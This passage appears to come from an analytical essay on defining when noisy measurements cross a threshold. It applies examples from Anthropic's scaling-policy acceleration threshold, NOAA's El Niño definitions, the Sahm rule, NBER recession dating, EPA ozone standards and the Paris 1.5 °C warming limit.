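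The policy has to state whether the threshold concerns the current score or an average over time, because the formula above for the best window applies only to the current score. If the threshold concerns the current score, averaging estimates it, and the lag is an error. If the threshold concerns the average itself, as in "a mean of 50 over the past year", then the yearly mean is the underlying value and has no lag.

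Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has an acceleration threshold that applies when the company observes or expects progress at double both the rate it would expect and the fastest "extended progress" it has seen without significant AI contributions to research. One footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations, and another defines doubling as making two years of baseline progress in one year. This could mean that Anthropic needs a full year of data, or the year could merely define the unit, just as a car can reach 100 kilometres an hour without driving for an hour. The definition doesn't specify how long the doubled rate has to last. The policy measures the baseline's minimum length in generations, which cover less time when models appear more often. An earlier version used a fixed baseline period, from early 2018 to early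 2024.

METR's assessment of Anthropic illustrates how much such choices matter. METR estimated the pace of progress from AECI, Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks into one score per model. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) gives the main estimate as 1.9 times the earlier rate, with a range from 1.1 to 2.9 across alternative analysis choices. The range extends well to both sides of 2, though not all of it comes from the choice of window. The baseline period also varies within the assessment. METR's headline conclusion compares recent progress with the rate between March 2024 and October 2025, but NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* quotes a sentence that compares the past year with October 2023 to October 2025. Both periods are defensible, so a company that hasn't committed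 to one in advance can choose between them knowing which produces a crossing.

### When a later fall should cancel a declaration

If a single reading of 50 is enough to declare the threshold crossed, later readings will often fall below 50 again. In the monthly example, this happens in about three later months on average, even though the underlying score keeps rising. The four-month mean falls below 50 again in only about 0.4 later months on average, and the six-month mean in 0.1.

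If the testers cancel a declaration whenever the score falls back below the threshold, they risk a mistake every month, just as they did before the crossing. Suppose the score has settled at 52 and they cancel after a single reading below 50. The chance that they wrongly cancel within a year is 99%. Setting the line for cancelling lower than the line for declaring reduces this risk. If they cancel only after a reading below 46, the chance is 56%, and if they apply that line to the four-month mean instead, it is under 2%. Both changes also make a mistaken declaration last longer, and if declarations can never be cancelled, a false alarm is permanent.

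How easy it should be to cancel a declaration depends on what could have caused the fall. A model whose weights stay the same doesn't become less capable, so if its score drops from 53 to 48 on a second test, the cause must be noise or a change in the test. The tester should therefore cancel only if the combined evidence shows that the first result was wrong. But the pace of AI progress can slow down, so a rate threshold needs a rule for real slowdowns as well as one for mistaken declarations. Anthropic's definition of its acceleration threshold includes neither.

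### Averaging models instead of runs

When testers run the same model ten times, all ten results estimate one underlying value, so averaging them reduces the noise without introducing a lag. Averaging the latest results of several models can introduce a lag, because each model has its own underlying value. If three successive models have true scores of 44, 46 and 55, their mean is 48.3, which is below a threshold of 50 even though the newest model is well above it. Running each model more times won't change that. Likewise, averaging the biology trials of Claude Opus 4, 4.5 and 4.6 wouldn't tell us whether Opus 4.5 had crossed the twofold line.

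For a level threshold, testers should average over runs of each model and judge each model separately, because a company's weaker models don't reduce the danger from its most capable one.

A rate threshold leaves them no such option, since a single model has no rate of progress. They need scores from several models, and these scatter around the trend for two reasons. The measurements are noisy, and some models really are better or worse than the trend would predict. If the real differences have a standard deviation of τ and the testers average r independent runs of each model, a model's score deviates from the trend with a standard deviation of

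√( τ² + σ²/r )

With τ = 3 and σ = 4, this is 5 points for one run and 3.6 for four, and no number of runs can bring it below 3. Beyond a certain point, only adding more models will make the estimate of the trend more precise.

Which models to include then becomes part of the rule. Mowshowitz reports in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that estimates of Anthropic's acceleration went from about 1.7 to about 1.9 when recent internal models were added to the released ones. Unreleased models bring the data closer to the present, which reduces the lag. But outsiders can't test them, and a company that decides case by case which internal models count has another way to influence the result.

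## Which rules do weather agencies, economists and air regulators use?

Weather agencies, economists and air regulators have applied thresholds to noisy data for decades, and their rules specify in advance much of what the word "sustained" leaves open. NOAA, the US weather and ocean agency, has one rule for warning of an El Niño and a stricter one for entering it in the historical record. US recessions have both a formula based on unemployment and a committee that decides much later. The US ozone standard uses a single formula covering three years.

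### El Niño: five overlapping seasons

El Niño is a warming of the east-central tropical Pacific that lasts many months and shifts rainfall and storm tracks around the world. NOAA tracks the temperature anomaly, the difference from the long-term average for that time of year, in a stretch of ocean along the equator called the Niño 3.4 region. An El Niño enters the historical record if the three-month running mean of the anomaly is at least 0.5 °C for five overlapping seasons in a row. April to June is one season and May to July is the next, so five seasons cover seven months.

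The running mean smooths out short-lived disturbances. The Climate Prediction Center's *ENSO* (2026), a set of slides from the NOAA office that forecasts El Niño, describes how winds over the Pacific can weaken for a few weeks and send a pulse of warm water eastward. Requiring five seasons adds less protection than five separate readings would, because neighbouring seasons share two of their three months. Even if monthly errors were independent, the errors of neighbouring seasons would have a correlation of 2/3. A single month that reads 0.9 °C too warm raises three seasonal averages by 0.3 °C each.

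The threshold is a convention. Australia's weather bureau uses 0.8 °C, according to the World Meteorological Organization's guide *Understanding ENSO Indices* (2026). In 2016–17, NOAA declared a La Niña, the cold counterpart of El Niño, and the Australian bureau did not.

That La Niña also exposed a problem with NOAA's baseline. NOAA calculated anomalies from a 30-year average that ended before the event, and moved the 30-year period forward every five years. L'Heureux, Tippett and colleagues explain in *A Relative Sea Surface Temperature Index for Classifying ENSO Events* (2024) that each move changed the most recent 15 years of readings. In 2016–17 the baseline made the Pacific look warmer than a centred average would have, so the La Niña looked weak. Its impacts were worse than the readings suggested, and underestimating it may have led to a smaller humanitarian response.

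NOAA therefore switched to a relative index on 1 February 2026, as it had announced in the National Weather Service's *Public Information Statement 26-05* (2026). If N is the anomaly in the Niño 3.4 region and T the average anomaly across the whole tropics, the relative index is

(N − T) × σ(N) / σ(N − T)

Subtracting T removes warming that the tropical oceans share. The fraction, a ratio of two standard deviations, gives the new index the same spread as the old one, so 0.5 °C still works as a threshold. The new index also follows rainfall in the tropical Pacific more closely. But L’Heureux and colleagues found that its forecasts for the first half of the year are slightly less accurate, because the tropical average was a fairly predictable part of the old index.

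### How past El Niños appear and disappear

The switch changed the historical record. The National Weather Service's *Relative Oceanic Niño Index (RONI)* (2026) lists three winters that no longer count as El Niños (1958–59, 2014–15 and 2019–20) and one that now does (1992–93). The peak of the 2023–24 event fell from 2.1 °C to 1.5 °C.

NOAA's routine baseline update in January 2026 lowered the normal temperature enough to reclassify the winter of 2019–20 as an El Niño, according to *A Historical El Niño (2019-2020) Created by a Climatology Update* (2026), a note on the private weather site Gujarat Weather. The relative index reversed the reclassification within weeks.

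A new set of ocean temperature data has since changed the record again. In the Climate Prediction Center's *Cold & Warm Episodes by Season*, which uses the older data, the relative index is 0.4 °C for January to March 2015. That season interrupts the run, so 2014–15 does not count as an El Niño. The meteorologist Jan Null uses the newer data in *El Niño and La Niña Years and Intensities*. Those data put the same season at 0.5 °C, and he counts 2014–15 and 1958–59 as El Niños again. Under a persistence rule, revising a single season by a tenth of a degree can add or remove a whole event.

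### The El Niño of 2026

NOAA warns the public before five seasons have passed. Its forecasters recognise "El Niño conditions" when the relative anomaly for a single month reaches 0.5 °C, the winds and rainfall above the Pacific have responded, and they expect the warmth to last for three months in a row. They then issue an El Niño Advisory, which they cancel with a final advisory when the conditions end.

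On 8 June 2026, the latest three-month value was 0.1 °C below normal. NOAA issued its El Niño advisory three days later, according to The Watchers' *El Niño develops, NOAA estimates 63% chance of a very strong event* (2026). In the University of Miami's *June 2026 ENSO update* (2026), the former lead writer of NOAA's El Niño blog dated the start of El Niño conditions to May. The three-month value still included March and April, when the ocean was cooler.

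In Null's table, the index then rose from 0.5 °C in April–June to 2.0 °C in August–October, the fifth season at or above the threshold. The event therefore met the historical definition nearly five months after the advisory. The Climate Prediction Center's slides set that threshold at 0.5 °C or more, but the public statement requires five seasons "greater than" 0.5 °C. If the first season was exactly 0.5 °C, the event would have met the stricter definition a month later.

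How strong the 2026 El Niño was depends on rounding and on which index is used. NOAA calls an El Niño very strong above 2.0 °C. The Watchers' *El Niño reaches 2.0°C on NOAA's index* (2026) gives the August to October value as 1.97 °C before rounding, below the 2.07 °C for the same season in 1997, and NOAA may revise the 2026 value for up to two months. On the old index, the 2026 event is stronger than the 1997 one, at 2.46 °C against 2.04 °C. By mid-November, forecasters gave it about a 60% chance of becoming the strongest since 1950, according to Mundo Now's *El Niño Could Reach Historic Intensity* (2026).

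### The Sahm rule for recessions

The economist Claudia Sahm proposed her rule in 2019 as a trigger for automatic payments to households, so that help would arrive early in a recession without waiting for Congress. Her *Sahm Rule Recession Indicator*, published by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, signals a recession when the three-month average of the unemployment rate rises at least 0.50 percentage points above the lowest three-month average of the previous 12 months.

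The rule uses an average because the unemployment rate comes from a survey of households, in which a monthly change of less than about 0.2 points is within the margin of error. The half-point margin works like a guard band. It also has to allow for a small bias, since the lowest of twelve noisy averages will usually be one whose errors made it too low. If each month's rate had an independent error of 0.1 points, the indicator would average a little under 0.1 points even when unemployment was not changing.

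Applied to past data, the rule had detected every US recession since 1970, usually within a few months of its start. In the summer of 2024 it signalled a recession, but none followed. Unemployment was 4.0% in May, 4.1% in June and 4.3% in July, an average of 4.13%. The lowest three-month average in the previous 12 months was 3.60%, from May to July 2023. The difference was 0.53 percentage points, just over the threshold.

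Sahm did not think the economy was in recession, although she warned that it was heading for one and wanted the Federal Reserve to cut interest rates. Unemployment can rise because employers lay people off, or because more people start looking for work than employers can immediately hire. Layoffs had driven the rise in past recessions. In 2024, Sahm argued, immigration and the aftermath of the pandemic had enlarged the workforce, so the indicator exaggerated the weakness. The indicator reached 0.57 in August and was back to 0.43 by October, while output kept growing through the second half of the year. The Federal Reserve cut rates in September, which makes the episode a slightly imperfect test, but a cut that late can't explain the growth in output that summer.

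The rule gave this false alarm because unemployment had risen for a different reason than in the recessions on which Sahm had based the rule. The rise was real, so more averaging would not have prevented the false alarm. If Congress had adopted her proposal, households would have received payments while the economy was growing.

Because the baseline moves, the indicator can fall while unemployment stays the same. In September 2024 the three-month average was 4.2%, the same as in August, but the indicator fell from 0.57 to 0.50 because the lowest earlier average had dropped out of the 12-month window. If unemployment rises and then stays high, the indicator eventually returns to zero. Its value of 0.00 in October 2026 therefore means only that unemployment was no higher than its low of the past year, which could itself have been high.

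The US statistics bureau also revises the unemployment rate each January. The St. Louis Fed keeps a separate version of the Sahm indicator, calculated from the figures available in each month, so researchers can check what the rule would have shown at the time. Testing on revised data can make an alarm look faster or more reliable than it was.

### A committee that waits

Economists usually judge the Sahm rule against the list of recessions kept by the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), a private non-profit. Its Business Cycle Dating Committee, a small group of economists, defines a recession as a significant fall in economic activity that spreads across the economy and lasts more than a few months. An extreme result on depth, spread or duration can partly make up for a weaker result on another. The committee examines several monthly series, including employment, household income,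 consumer spending and industrial production, but has no fixed formula for weighting them.

The series are noisy and often disagree, and the agencies that publish them revise them for months or years. The committee deals with this by waiting until it is confident both that a turning point occurred and of the month in which it did. These were its decisions on the last two recessions:

| Turning point | Month | Announced | Delay |
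|---|---|---|---|
| Start | December 2007 | 1 December 2008 | about 12 months |
| End | June 2009 | 20 September 2010 | about 15 months |
| Start | February 2020 | 8 June 2020 | about 4 months |
| End | April 2020 | 19 July 2021 | about 15 months |

In 2008, official estimates still showed output growing in the second quarter, and measures of output and income gave no clear date for the peak. The committee relied heavily on employment, which had fallen every month since December 2007. By the time it announced the recession, Lehman Brothers had failed and the financial crisis was well under way. On today's revised figures, the Sahm indicator had reached its threshold with the February 2008 data.

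The pandemic recession of 2020 was so deep and widespread that the committee announced it in June, four months after it began, even though a contraction normally has to last longer to qualify. That was quick by the committee's standards, but the recession had already ended in April, and the committee took another year to decide that it had.

Such delays would be unacceptable in a warning system, but they give researchers a stable record. The committee has not changed a date since it was formed in 1978. In April 2010 it declined to say that the recession was over, even though most indicators had turned up, because the data were preliminary. Relying on judgement also lets it handle unusual cases such as the 2020 recession, which a fixed minimum length would have excluded. However, nobody outside the committee can apply its rule and be sure of getting the same answer.

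### Ozone: the fourth-worst day of the year

Ground-level ozone forms when sunlight acts on pollution from vehicles and industry, and it damages the lungs. Since 2015, the limit set by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has been 0.070 parts per million. To check a monitoring site against it, officials calculate a number called the design value:

1. For each day, they take the highest average over any eight hours.
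2. For each year, they take the fourth-highest of these daily values.
3. They average the results for three consecutive years and drop any digits after the third decimal place.

A site with fourth-highest values of 0.069, 0.070 and 0.074 has a design value of 0.071 and fails. Officials drop digits after the third decimal place, so an average of 0.0709 would pass.

Most of the noise in ozone readings comes from the weather. A hot, still summer produces more ozone than a cool, windy one even if emissions are the same. An annual mean would be steady, but it would include hundreds of harmless days, so a city could meet the limit while its residents breathed dangerous air for several weeks. An annual maximum measures the worst air but depends on a single day.

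The fourth-highest value still describes bad days and is much more stable. Suppose that days are independent and that high readings become rarer exponentially, with a scale of β. The variance of the k-th highest reading is then approximately

β² × ( 1/k² + 1/(k + 1)² + 1/(k + 2)² + … )

The standard deviation is 1.28β for a single year's maximum and 0.53β for its fourth-highest daily reading. Averaging the fourth-highest reading over three years reduces the standard deviation to 0.31β, about a quarter of that for the maximum. The reduction is smaller in practice because hot days come in spells, so one bad week can produce all four of the highest readings.

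This stability has drawbacks. The three worst days of each year have no effect on the result, however high their readings are. The three-year average also lags behind any improvement, and one bad summer affects it for three years.

The EPA can also exclude days affected by exceptional events, such as wildfires. The state must show that the event caused the high reading, that nobody could reasonably have controlled or prevented it, and that it was either natural or a human activity unlikely to recur at that place. Excluding a day from the top four moves each lower day up one rank. Suppose the 0.074 in the example came from a year whose six highest values were 0.081, 0.078, 0.076, 0.074, 0.071 and 0.070. If the EPA excludes two of the top four because of smoke, the fourth-highest value becomes 0.070, the design value falls to 0.069, and the site passes.

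In 2023 the EPA excluded two smoky days in June 2022 at a monitor in Detroit. This lowered the design value from 0.071 to 0.070, and the agency declared that the area met the standard. The Sierra Club, an environmental group, challenged the decision in court. Excluding smoke makes sense if the purpose is to judge local pollution controls, which can't prevent smoke from a distant fire. But people still breathed the ozone, so a rule about exposure should count those days. States also have no reason to ask the EPA to remove unusually clean days, so exclusions only lower the design value.

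### Real-time alarms and retrospective dates

An alarm is a decision to act on the evidence available now, while a retrospective date is a finding about when something began and can use later evidence too. NOAA's advisory and the Sahm rule are alarms, and the five-season definition and the NBER's announcements are retrospective. Ozone rules include both kinds. A single day above 0.070 ppm is enough for an official air-quality warning to people with asthma, but it takes three years of readings for a region to fail the standard.

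If a retrospective rule is used as an alarm, the warning comes too late. If NOAA had waited for five seasons in 2026, it would have announced the El Niño in November, after some of its effects had reached the United States. Using an alarm as the historical record would put false alarms in the record, such as a recession in 2024.

Alarms and after-the-fact dates are still linked, because people can count false alarms and measure delays only after somebody has established what happened and when. The dates have to come from better evidence than the alarm was based on, but a fair test of the alarm has to use only the data available at the time. Anthropic's acceleration threshold also covers expected progress, so a declaration that it has been crossed can be an alarm, like NOAA's advisory, without fixing the date on which the pace doubled.

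| Rule | Window | Persistence condition | Delay | Later revision of data | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| El Niño Advisory | One month, plus a forecast | Forecasters expect three months of warmth | Weeks | Recent values can change for two months | Governments and aid agencies prepare |
| El Niño in the historical record | Three-month mean | Five overlapping seasons | At least seven months from the start of the first season | New baselines and data sets add or remove events | Classification of past events |
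| Sahm rule | Three-month mean against the low of the previous 12 months | None | Usually a few months | Unemployment figures change each January | Warning; proposed trigger for payments |
| NBER committee | No fixed window | More than a few months, with exceptions | 4 to 15 months for the last two recessions | The committee waits for most revisions | Reference dates for research |
| Ozone standard | Three calendar years | Fourth-highest day of each year | Up to three years of readings, then official review | The EPA may exclude exceptional events | Compulsory pollution controls |

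## When has the world passed 1.5 °C of warming?

Anyone with the data can use NOAA's rule for El Niño or the EPA's rule for ozone to check whether a threshold has been crossed. The Paris Agreement on climate change has no such rule for its 1.5 °C threshold. In that 2015 agreement, nearly 200 countries agreed to hold global warming well below 2 °C above pre-industrial levels and to pursue efforts to limit it to 1.5 °C. Warming averaged more than 1.5 °C in 2024 and almost certainly will in 2026, but climate agencies count neither year as a crossing of the limit.

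### A limit without a crossing rule

The agreement doesn't explain how to measure the level of warming, as the University of Leeds notes in *Leaders must agree on how to measure 1.5 °C of global warming*. A 2022 UN decision clarified that the goal "is assessed over a period of decades" (quoted in Bevacqua, Schleussner and Zscheischler (2025), *A year above 1.5 °C signals that Earth is most probably within …*), so a single hot year is not enough. But the decision leaves open how many decades to average, which year in the period counts as the crossing, and how certain the result has to be. The number of decades matters because, if warming continued at its present pace, the mean of the last 30 years would be more than 0.1 °C below the mean of the last 20.

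The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for governments, uses a more exact definition. It averages the global temperature over 20 years, compares the result with the average for 1850–1900, and dates a crossing to the middle of the first 20-year period that reaches the threshold. Averaging over 20 years evens out El Niño and most other natural swings, but it delays confirmation by ten years. The 20-year mean reached 1.0 °C in the period that ended in 2021, so that crossing dates from 2011, ten years before observations could confirm it. If the world crosses 1.5 °C in 2030, observations alone will not confirm it until about 2040. In Scientific American's *How Will Climate Scientists Know When the World Gets to the 1.5 C Mark?*, Chris Hewitt of the World Meteorological Organization (WMO) says that learning of a crossing five or ten years late is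 "probably not very helpful" to policymakers.

At the 2023 climate summit in Dubai, governments noted global warming of "about 1.1 °C", an outdated figure. As Betts, Belcher and colleagues (2024) point out in *Approaching 1.5°C: What is the Current Global Warming Level?*, that was the average for 2011–2020.

### Other ways to measure current warming

Betts and his colleagues compared the alternatives in *Approaching 1.5°C*, a 2023 comment in the journal *Nature*. In the supplement, they wrote that an indicator should identify a crossing without delay and be consistent with the IPCC's definition. If it were inconsistent, a crossing might seem to come earlier or later than the IPCC projected merely because it was measured differently.

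The mean of the last ten years, dated to its midpoint, shortens the wait to five years. Other indicators estimate warming in the present. Copernicus, the European Union's climate monitoring service, fits a straight line to the last 30 years and uses the line's value at the end. LOESS (locally estimated scatterplot smoothing) fits a curve piece by piece and gives nearby years the most weight, so it can follow a bend that a straight line would miss. To estimate human-induced warming, researchers calculate how much warming the measured changes in greenhouse gases and aerosols (fine particles, many of which cool the planet) should have caused.

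The authors' own proposal, the Current Global Warming Level, averages the last ten observed years with ten forecast ones. They calculated when each indicator passed three earlier levels of warming:

| Indicator | 0.5 °C | 1.0 °C | 1.2 °C | Latest value, mostly for 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the last 20 years | 1985 (known in 1995) | 2011 (known in 2021) | not yet known | 1.03 °C |
| Mean of the last 10 years | 1983 (known in 1988) | 2012 (known in 2017) | not yet known | 1.15 °C |
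| End of 30-year trend, Copernicus data | no value | 2016 | 2021 | 1.24 °C (September 2023) |
| End of 30-year trend, IPCC-style data | 1988 | 2013 | 2022 | 1.23 °C |
| LOESS | 1984 | 2012 | 2021 | 1.24 °C |
| Human-induced warming | 1982 | 2012 | 2020 | 1.26 °C |
| Ten observed years + WMO forecast | 1988 | 2011 | 2018 | 1.31 °C |
| Ten observed years + UK projection | no value | 2014 | 2020 | 1.25 °C |

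The dates for 1.0 °C range from 2011 to 2016. Neither method nor data alone explains the whole spread. The two 30-year trends use the same method but still differ by three years. At 0.02 to 0.03 °C of warming a year, a difference of less than 0.1 °C between them is enough to shift the date that much.

Ordinary year-to-year noise only slightly reduces the precision of the up-to-date indicators. Bevacqua and colleagues estimate that single years vary around the trend with a standard deviation of 0.084 °C. If the errors were independent, the standard deviation would be 0.019 °C for a 20-year mean, 0.027 °C for a 10-year mean and 0.030 °C for the end of a 30-year line. However, a straight line through 30 years will end too low if warming has accelerated.

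Betts and colleagues reject the existing up-to-date indicators because they don't match the IPCC's 20-year definition. They also object that human-induced warming leaves out natural changes, although people and ecosystems experience the actual temperature. But Bevacqua and colleagues point out that the UN goal refers only to warming caused by humans. More accurate measurements can't settle this disagreement, because it is about which quantity to measure. The choice makes little practical difference for now, since Forster, Walsh and colleagues (2026), in *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025*, put average warming over 2016–2025 at 1.26 °C, of which humans caused 1.24 °C.

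### Joining observations to a forecast

The proposed indicator is the average of two ten-year means, one observed and one forecast. As observations replace the forecast, it becomes the IPCC's 20-year mean, so researchers can eventually check every declaration based on it. POST, the UK Parliament's research office, says the method performs well when applied to the past. In the table, the indicator with WMO's forecast puts the 1.0 °C crossing in 2011, the same year as the 20-year mean, but is three years late for 0.5 °C. With the UK projection, it is three years late for 1.0 °C. These errors are small compared with the ten-year wait for the 20-year mean.

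Half of any error in the forecast carries over to the indicator. If the forecast for the next decade is 0.1 °C too warm, the indicator will be 0.05 °C too high and, at the present pace of warming, will show a crossing about two years early.

For 2022, the choice of forecast affected the estimate more than the assumed emissions did. The UK projections gave 1.23, 1.25 and 1.24 °C under low, intermediate and higher emissions, while WMO's forecast gave 1.31 °C. The last ten observed years averaged 1.15 °C, so the average for the next ten must have been about 1.47 °C in WMO's forecast and between 1.31 and 1.35 °C in the UK projections. WMO's annual figures for 2023 to 2025, reported in Jeong's (2026) Korean-language article *Is There a Will to Respond to Climate Change?*, average 1.48 °C, so its forecast looks closer so far. But three years are a poor test of a ten-year forecast, especially when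 they include an El Niño.

Cannon (2025), in *Twelve months at 1.5 °C signals earlier than expected breach of Paris Agreement threshold*, raises a more basic objection. A forecast depends on assumptions about future influences on the climate, and it will date the crossing wrongly if those assumptions leave something out, such as a large volcanic eruption, which could cool the planet for a few years. *New report suggests more global temperature records ahead* explains that WMO is confident in its forecasts of global annual temperature because its methods do very well when tested on past years. Such tests can't show how accurate a forecast will be under an influence that was absent from those years.

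I think the proposal is still a good basis for an early declaration, as long as nobody treats its date as final. NOAA's El Niño advisories also depend on a forecast. A climate rule that uses a forecast would need to specify which one, and what happens if later observations contradict it.

### What one hot year shows

A single year above 1.5 °C can still be informative under the IPCC's definition. Bevacqua and colleagues asked whether the first such year falls within the first 20-year period that averages 1.5 °C. For the lower thresholds of 0.6, 0.7, 0.8, 0.9 and 1.0 °C, the first year above the threshold always fell within the first 20-year period whose average reached it. These five results aren't independent, because they come from one temperature record and neighbouring thresholds can share the same hot years.

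The researchers then turned to climate models. They kept those whose warming between 1981 and 2014 was compatible with observations, and took one simulation from each. In every simulation, they found the first year at or above 1.5 °C and the start of the first 20-year period with an average of at least 1.5 °C. If the period started in or before the hot year, they counted the year as falling within it. The results depended on emissions:

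| Emissions scenario | Hot year within the 20-year period | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Very low (SSP1-1.9) | 9 of 12 simulations | 75% |
| Low (SSP1-2.6) | 19 of 26 | 73% |
| Intermediate (SSP2-4.5) | 26 of 26 | 100% |
| High (SSP3-7.0) | 24 of 24 | 100% |
| Very high (SSP5-8.5) | 24 of 25 | 96% |

The intermediate scenario is closest to current policies. Bevacqua and colleagues conclude that, without ambitious emissions cuts, the first year at 1.5 °C is virtually certain to fall within the 20-year period. They warn against reading the percentages as exact probabilities, because the available models are not a representative sample of possible futures.

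A simple calculation shows why the shares are so high. Suppose the long-term temperature rises by 0.026 °C a year, the rate the researchers use for the past decade, and single years scatter around it with a standard deviation of 0.084 °C. The 20-year period starts about ten years before the trend reaches 1.5 °C, when it is still about 0.25 °C short. To reach 1.5 °C before then, a year would have to be about three standard deviations warmer than the trend, which has a chance of roughly one in a thousand. A slower trend or larger scatter makes an early hot year more likely. Bevacqua and colleagues found the same pattern when they simulated 20,000 temperature series for each combination of trend and scatter.

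The IPCC dates the crossing of 1.5 °C to the middle of the 20-year period, ten years after it starts, so the world can be within the period without having crossed the threshold. If 2024 lies within it, the crossing should come by about 2034, only slightly later than many scientists already expected. Eos, in *We’re About to Reach the Paris Agreement Limit, If We Haven’t Already*, quotes the climate scientist Robert Rohde, who was not involved in the research: "We already know a version of this". Unless emissions fall fast, it is virtually certain that the period has begun, but Insurance Journal's headline *It’s ‘Virtually Certain’ the World Has Already Breached 1.5C Warming Limit* (2025) applied that certainty to the crossing itself. Knowing that the period has begun is useful for planning, because the effects that scientists expect at 1.5 °C may start to appear during it.

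The finding also assumes that warming continues. Bevacqua and colleagues simulated a change in the trend straight after the first hot year. Warming would have to slow to about 0.005 °C a year, a fifth of the recent rate, to lower the chance that the first hot year falls within the 20-year period to about 50%. The simple calculation gives much the same answer. About half the time, the first hot year comes at least two years before the trend reaches 1.5 °C, when the trend is about 0.05 °C short. If warming then slows to 0.005 °C a year, the next 20 years will average about 0.05 °C above that starting level, so the chance that they reach 1.5 °C is close to 50%.

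However, 2024 was probably not a typical first hot year. Forster and colleagues put human-induced warming at 1.37 °C in 2025, rising by 0.027 °C a year, which implies about 1.34 °C in 2024. At that rate, the trend was still nearly six years from 1.5 °C, and in the simple calculation the first hot year comes that early only about 6% of the time. The 20 years from 2024 would then average at least 1.5 °C only if warming continued at about 0.017 °C a year or faster, so a slowdown of around 40% might keep their average below 1.5 °C. That is much less than the 80% slowdown in the simulations.

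### Twelve months in a row, or three separate years

If 2024 really came so early, either it was an unusually warm year for the long-term level or the long-term level was higher than Forster and colleagues estimate. Cannon's study is relevant to this question. June 2024 was the twelfth consecutive month in which the global temperature was at least 1.5 °C above pre-industrial levels. Requiring twelve such months in a row is a persistence rule. It is stricter than a yearly average, which can exceed 1.5 °C even if some months are below it.

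Cannon looked for the first such run in each of 26 climate simulations under the intermediate scenario, and compared its date with the year when the 20-year centred mean crossed 1.5 °C. Some models are too sensitive to greenhouse gases, so he gave more weight to those whose sensitivity agrees with other evidence. In most simulations, the long-term crossing came well before the first twelve-month run. Climate Analytics, in *Reaching the Paris Agreement’s 1.5°C limit* (2025), summarises the result as a 60 to 80% probability that long-term warming had already reached 1.5 °C. According to Discover Magazine's *A Rapidly Warming Earth May Breach the Paris Agreement Within the Decade*, the simulations also imply that the crossing will probably come before 2029.

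The choice of data weakens this result. Climate Analytics, a climate research and policy institute, objects that the twelve-month run appears in some temperature records but not in others, and that Cannon used the two warmest. A record that reads a few hundredths of a degree higher will show such a run sooner for the same actual warming.

Both studies also depend on models whose scenarios begin in 2015. These leave out cleaner shipping fuel, which has reduced the cooling effect of pollution since 2020, and the Tonga eruption of 2022, which put water vapour into the stratosphere. Cannon acknowledges that if such influences caused much of the recent heat, a twelve-month run in the real world may not mean what it means in a simulation. The early run could then reflect something missing from the models rather than an early crossing. This problem affects Bevacqua and colleagues' conclusion less.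 In the intermediate scenario, the first hot year fell well inside the 20-year period, so their conclusion would probably hold even if an extra influence brought that year forward somewhat.

Eos reports that both sets of authors say they haven't shown that the world has crossed the limit. That seems right to me. The direct estimates of long-term warming are below 1.5 °C, and the 60 to 80% figure depends on two warm data sets and on models with known gaps. The following year's temperature doesn't show whether the limit has been crossed either, because WMO's figure of 1.43 °C for 2025 would be unsurprising whether the long-term level was 1.4 or 1.5 °C.

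Another approach is to count hot years without requiring them to be consecutive. Jackson, Schleussner and colleagues (2024), in *An early warning of the risks of crossing global warming thresholds*, found that a single year above 1.5 °C can come up to 12 years before human-induced warming reaches that level. Under current policies, once three such years have occurred, human-induced warming has very likely (at least a 90% chance) reached 1.5 °C. After 2024 and 2026, one more such year would meet this condition. If that year is 2027, the same strong El Niño will have warmed both 2026 and 2027, so the two years will not be independent evidence.

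### The figures at the end of 2026

The shorter the period, the higher the latest readings tend to be, because El Niño has made recent months exceptionally warm:

| Measure | Period | Warming above 1850–1900 |
|---|---|---|
| Copernicus, monthly | November 2026 | 2.05 °C (preliminary) |
| Copernicus, monthly | October 2026 | 1.75 °C |
| Copernicus, predicted annual mean | 2026 | 1.56 to 1.61 °C |
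| WMO, nine-month mean | January–September 2026 | 1.47 ± 0.13 °C |
| WMO, annual mean | 2025 | 1.43 ± 0.13 °C |
| WMO, annual mean | 2024 | 1.55 ± 0.13 °C |
| WMO, annual mean | 2023 | 1.46 ± 0.13 °C |
| Human-induced warming | 2025 | 1.37 °C |
| Ten-year observed mean | 2016–2025 | 1.26 °C (1.13 to 1.36) |

November 2026 was the first month on record above 2 °C (The Straits Times, *Global warming hits new monthly high as November tops 2 deg C*, 2026). This does not show that long-term warming has reached 2 °C, just as 2024 did not show that it had reached 1.5 °C. The prediction for the whole of 2026 comes from El Litoral's *Advierten que 2026 será el segundo año más caluroso de la historia* (2026). WMO's lower figure in *State of the climate in 2026 gives new meaning to phrase “off the charts”* (2026) covers only the first nine months, so it excludes the two warmest readings in the table.

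Whether an average has reached the threshold can also depend on the data set. Copernicus found that the three years from 2023 to 2025 averaged more than 1.5 °C, according to Global Government Forum's *Global warming could breach 1.5°C more than a decade earlier than predicted* (2026). WMO's figures, which combine several data sets, average 1.48 °C for the same years. Copernicus also expects the four-year mean for 2023–2026 to exceed 1.5 °C, as Xinhua reports in *2026 virtually certain to exceed 1.5-degree Celsius warming threshold* (2026). But El Niño can still raise a four-year mean noticeably.

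Most of WMO's margin of ±0.13 °C comes from uncertainty about the 1850–1900 baseline. Measurements from that period are sparse. According to a WMO text on mts.kg, the organisation compares each year with 1981–2010 and then adds 0.69 °C for the warming before that. The added figure is uncertain by 0.12 °C, and the same error affects every later year's figure, so averaging over 20 years doesn't reduce it. At the present pace, the world takes more than four years to warm by 0.12 °C, so even with complete observations, scientists may be unable to date the crossing to within four years either way. Governments could adopt a fixed figure for the earlier warming, which would make the official date exact but no more accurate.

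Forecasts of when warming will pass 1.5 °C agree more closely than these uncertainties would suggest. Earth System Science Data, which published the study by Forster and colleagues, reported in June 2026 that human-induced warming should pass 1.5 °C in about four years. Copernicus also considers a long-term crossing possible by 2030. The IPCC's best estimate under intermediate emissions was 2031, with a range from 2024 to 2043, according to the climate science website Skeptical Science. These forecasts rely on similar models and much of the same data, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent.

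WMO forecasts a 75% chance that average warming for 2026–2030 will exceed 1.5 °C, according to Down To Earth's *Global temperatures at or near record levels for next 5 years*. In September 2026, the UN Environment Programme told governments to prepare for warming to pass 1.5 °C because emissions cuts had been too slow to prevent it.

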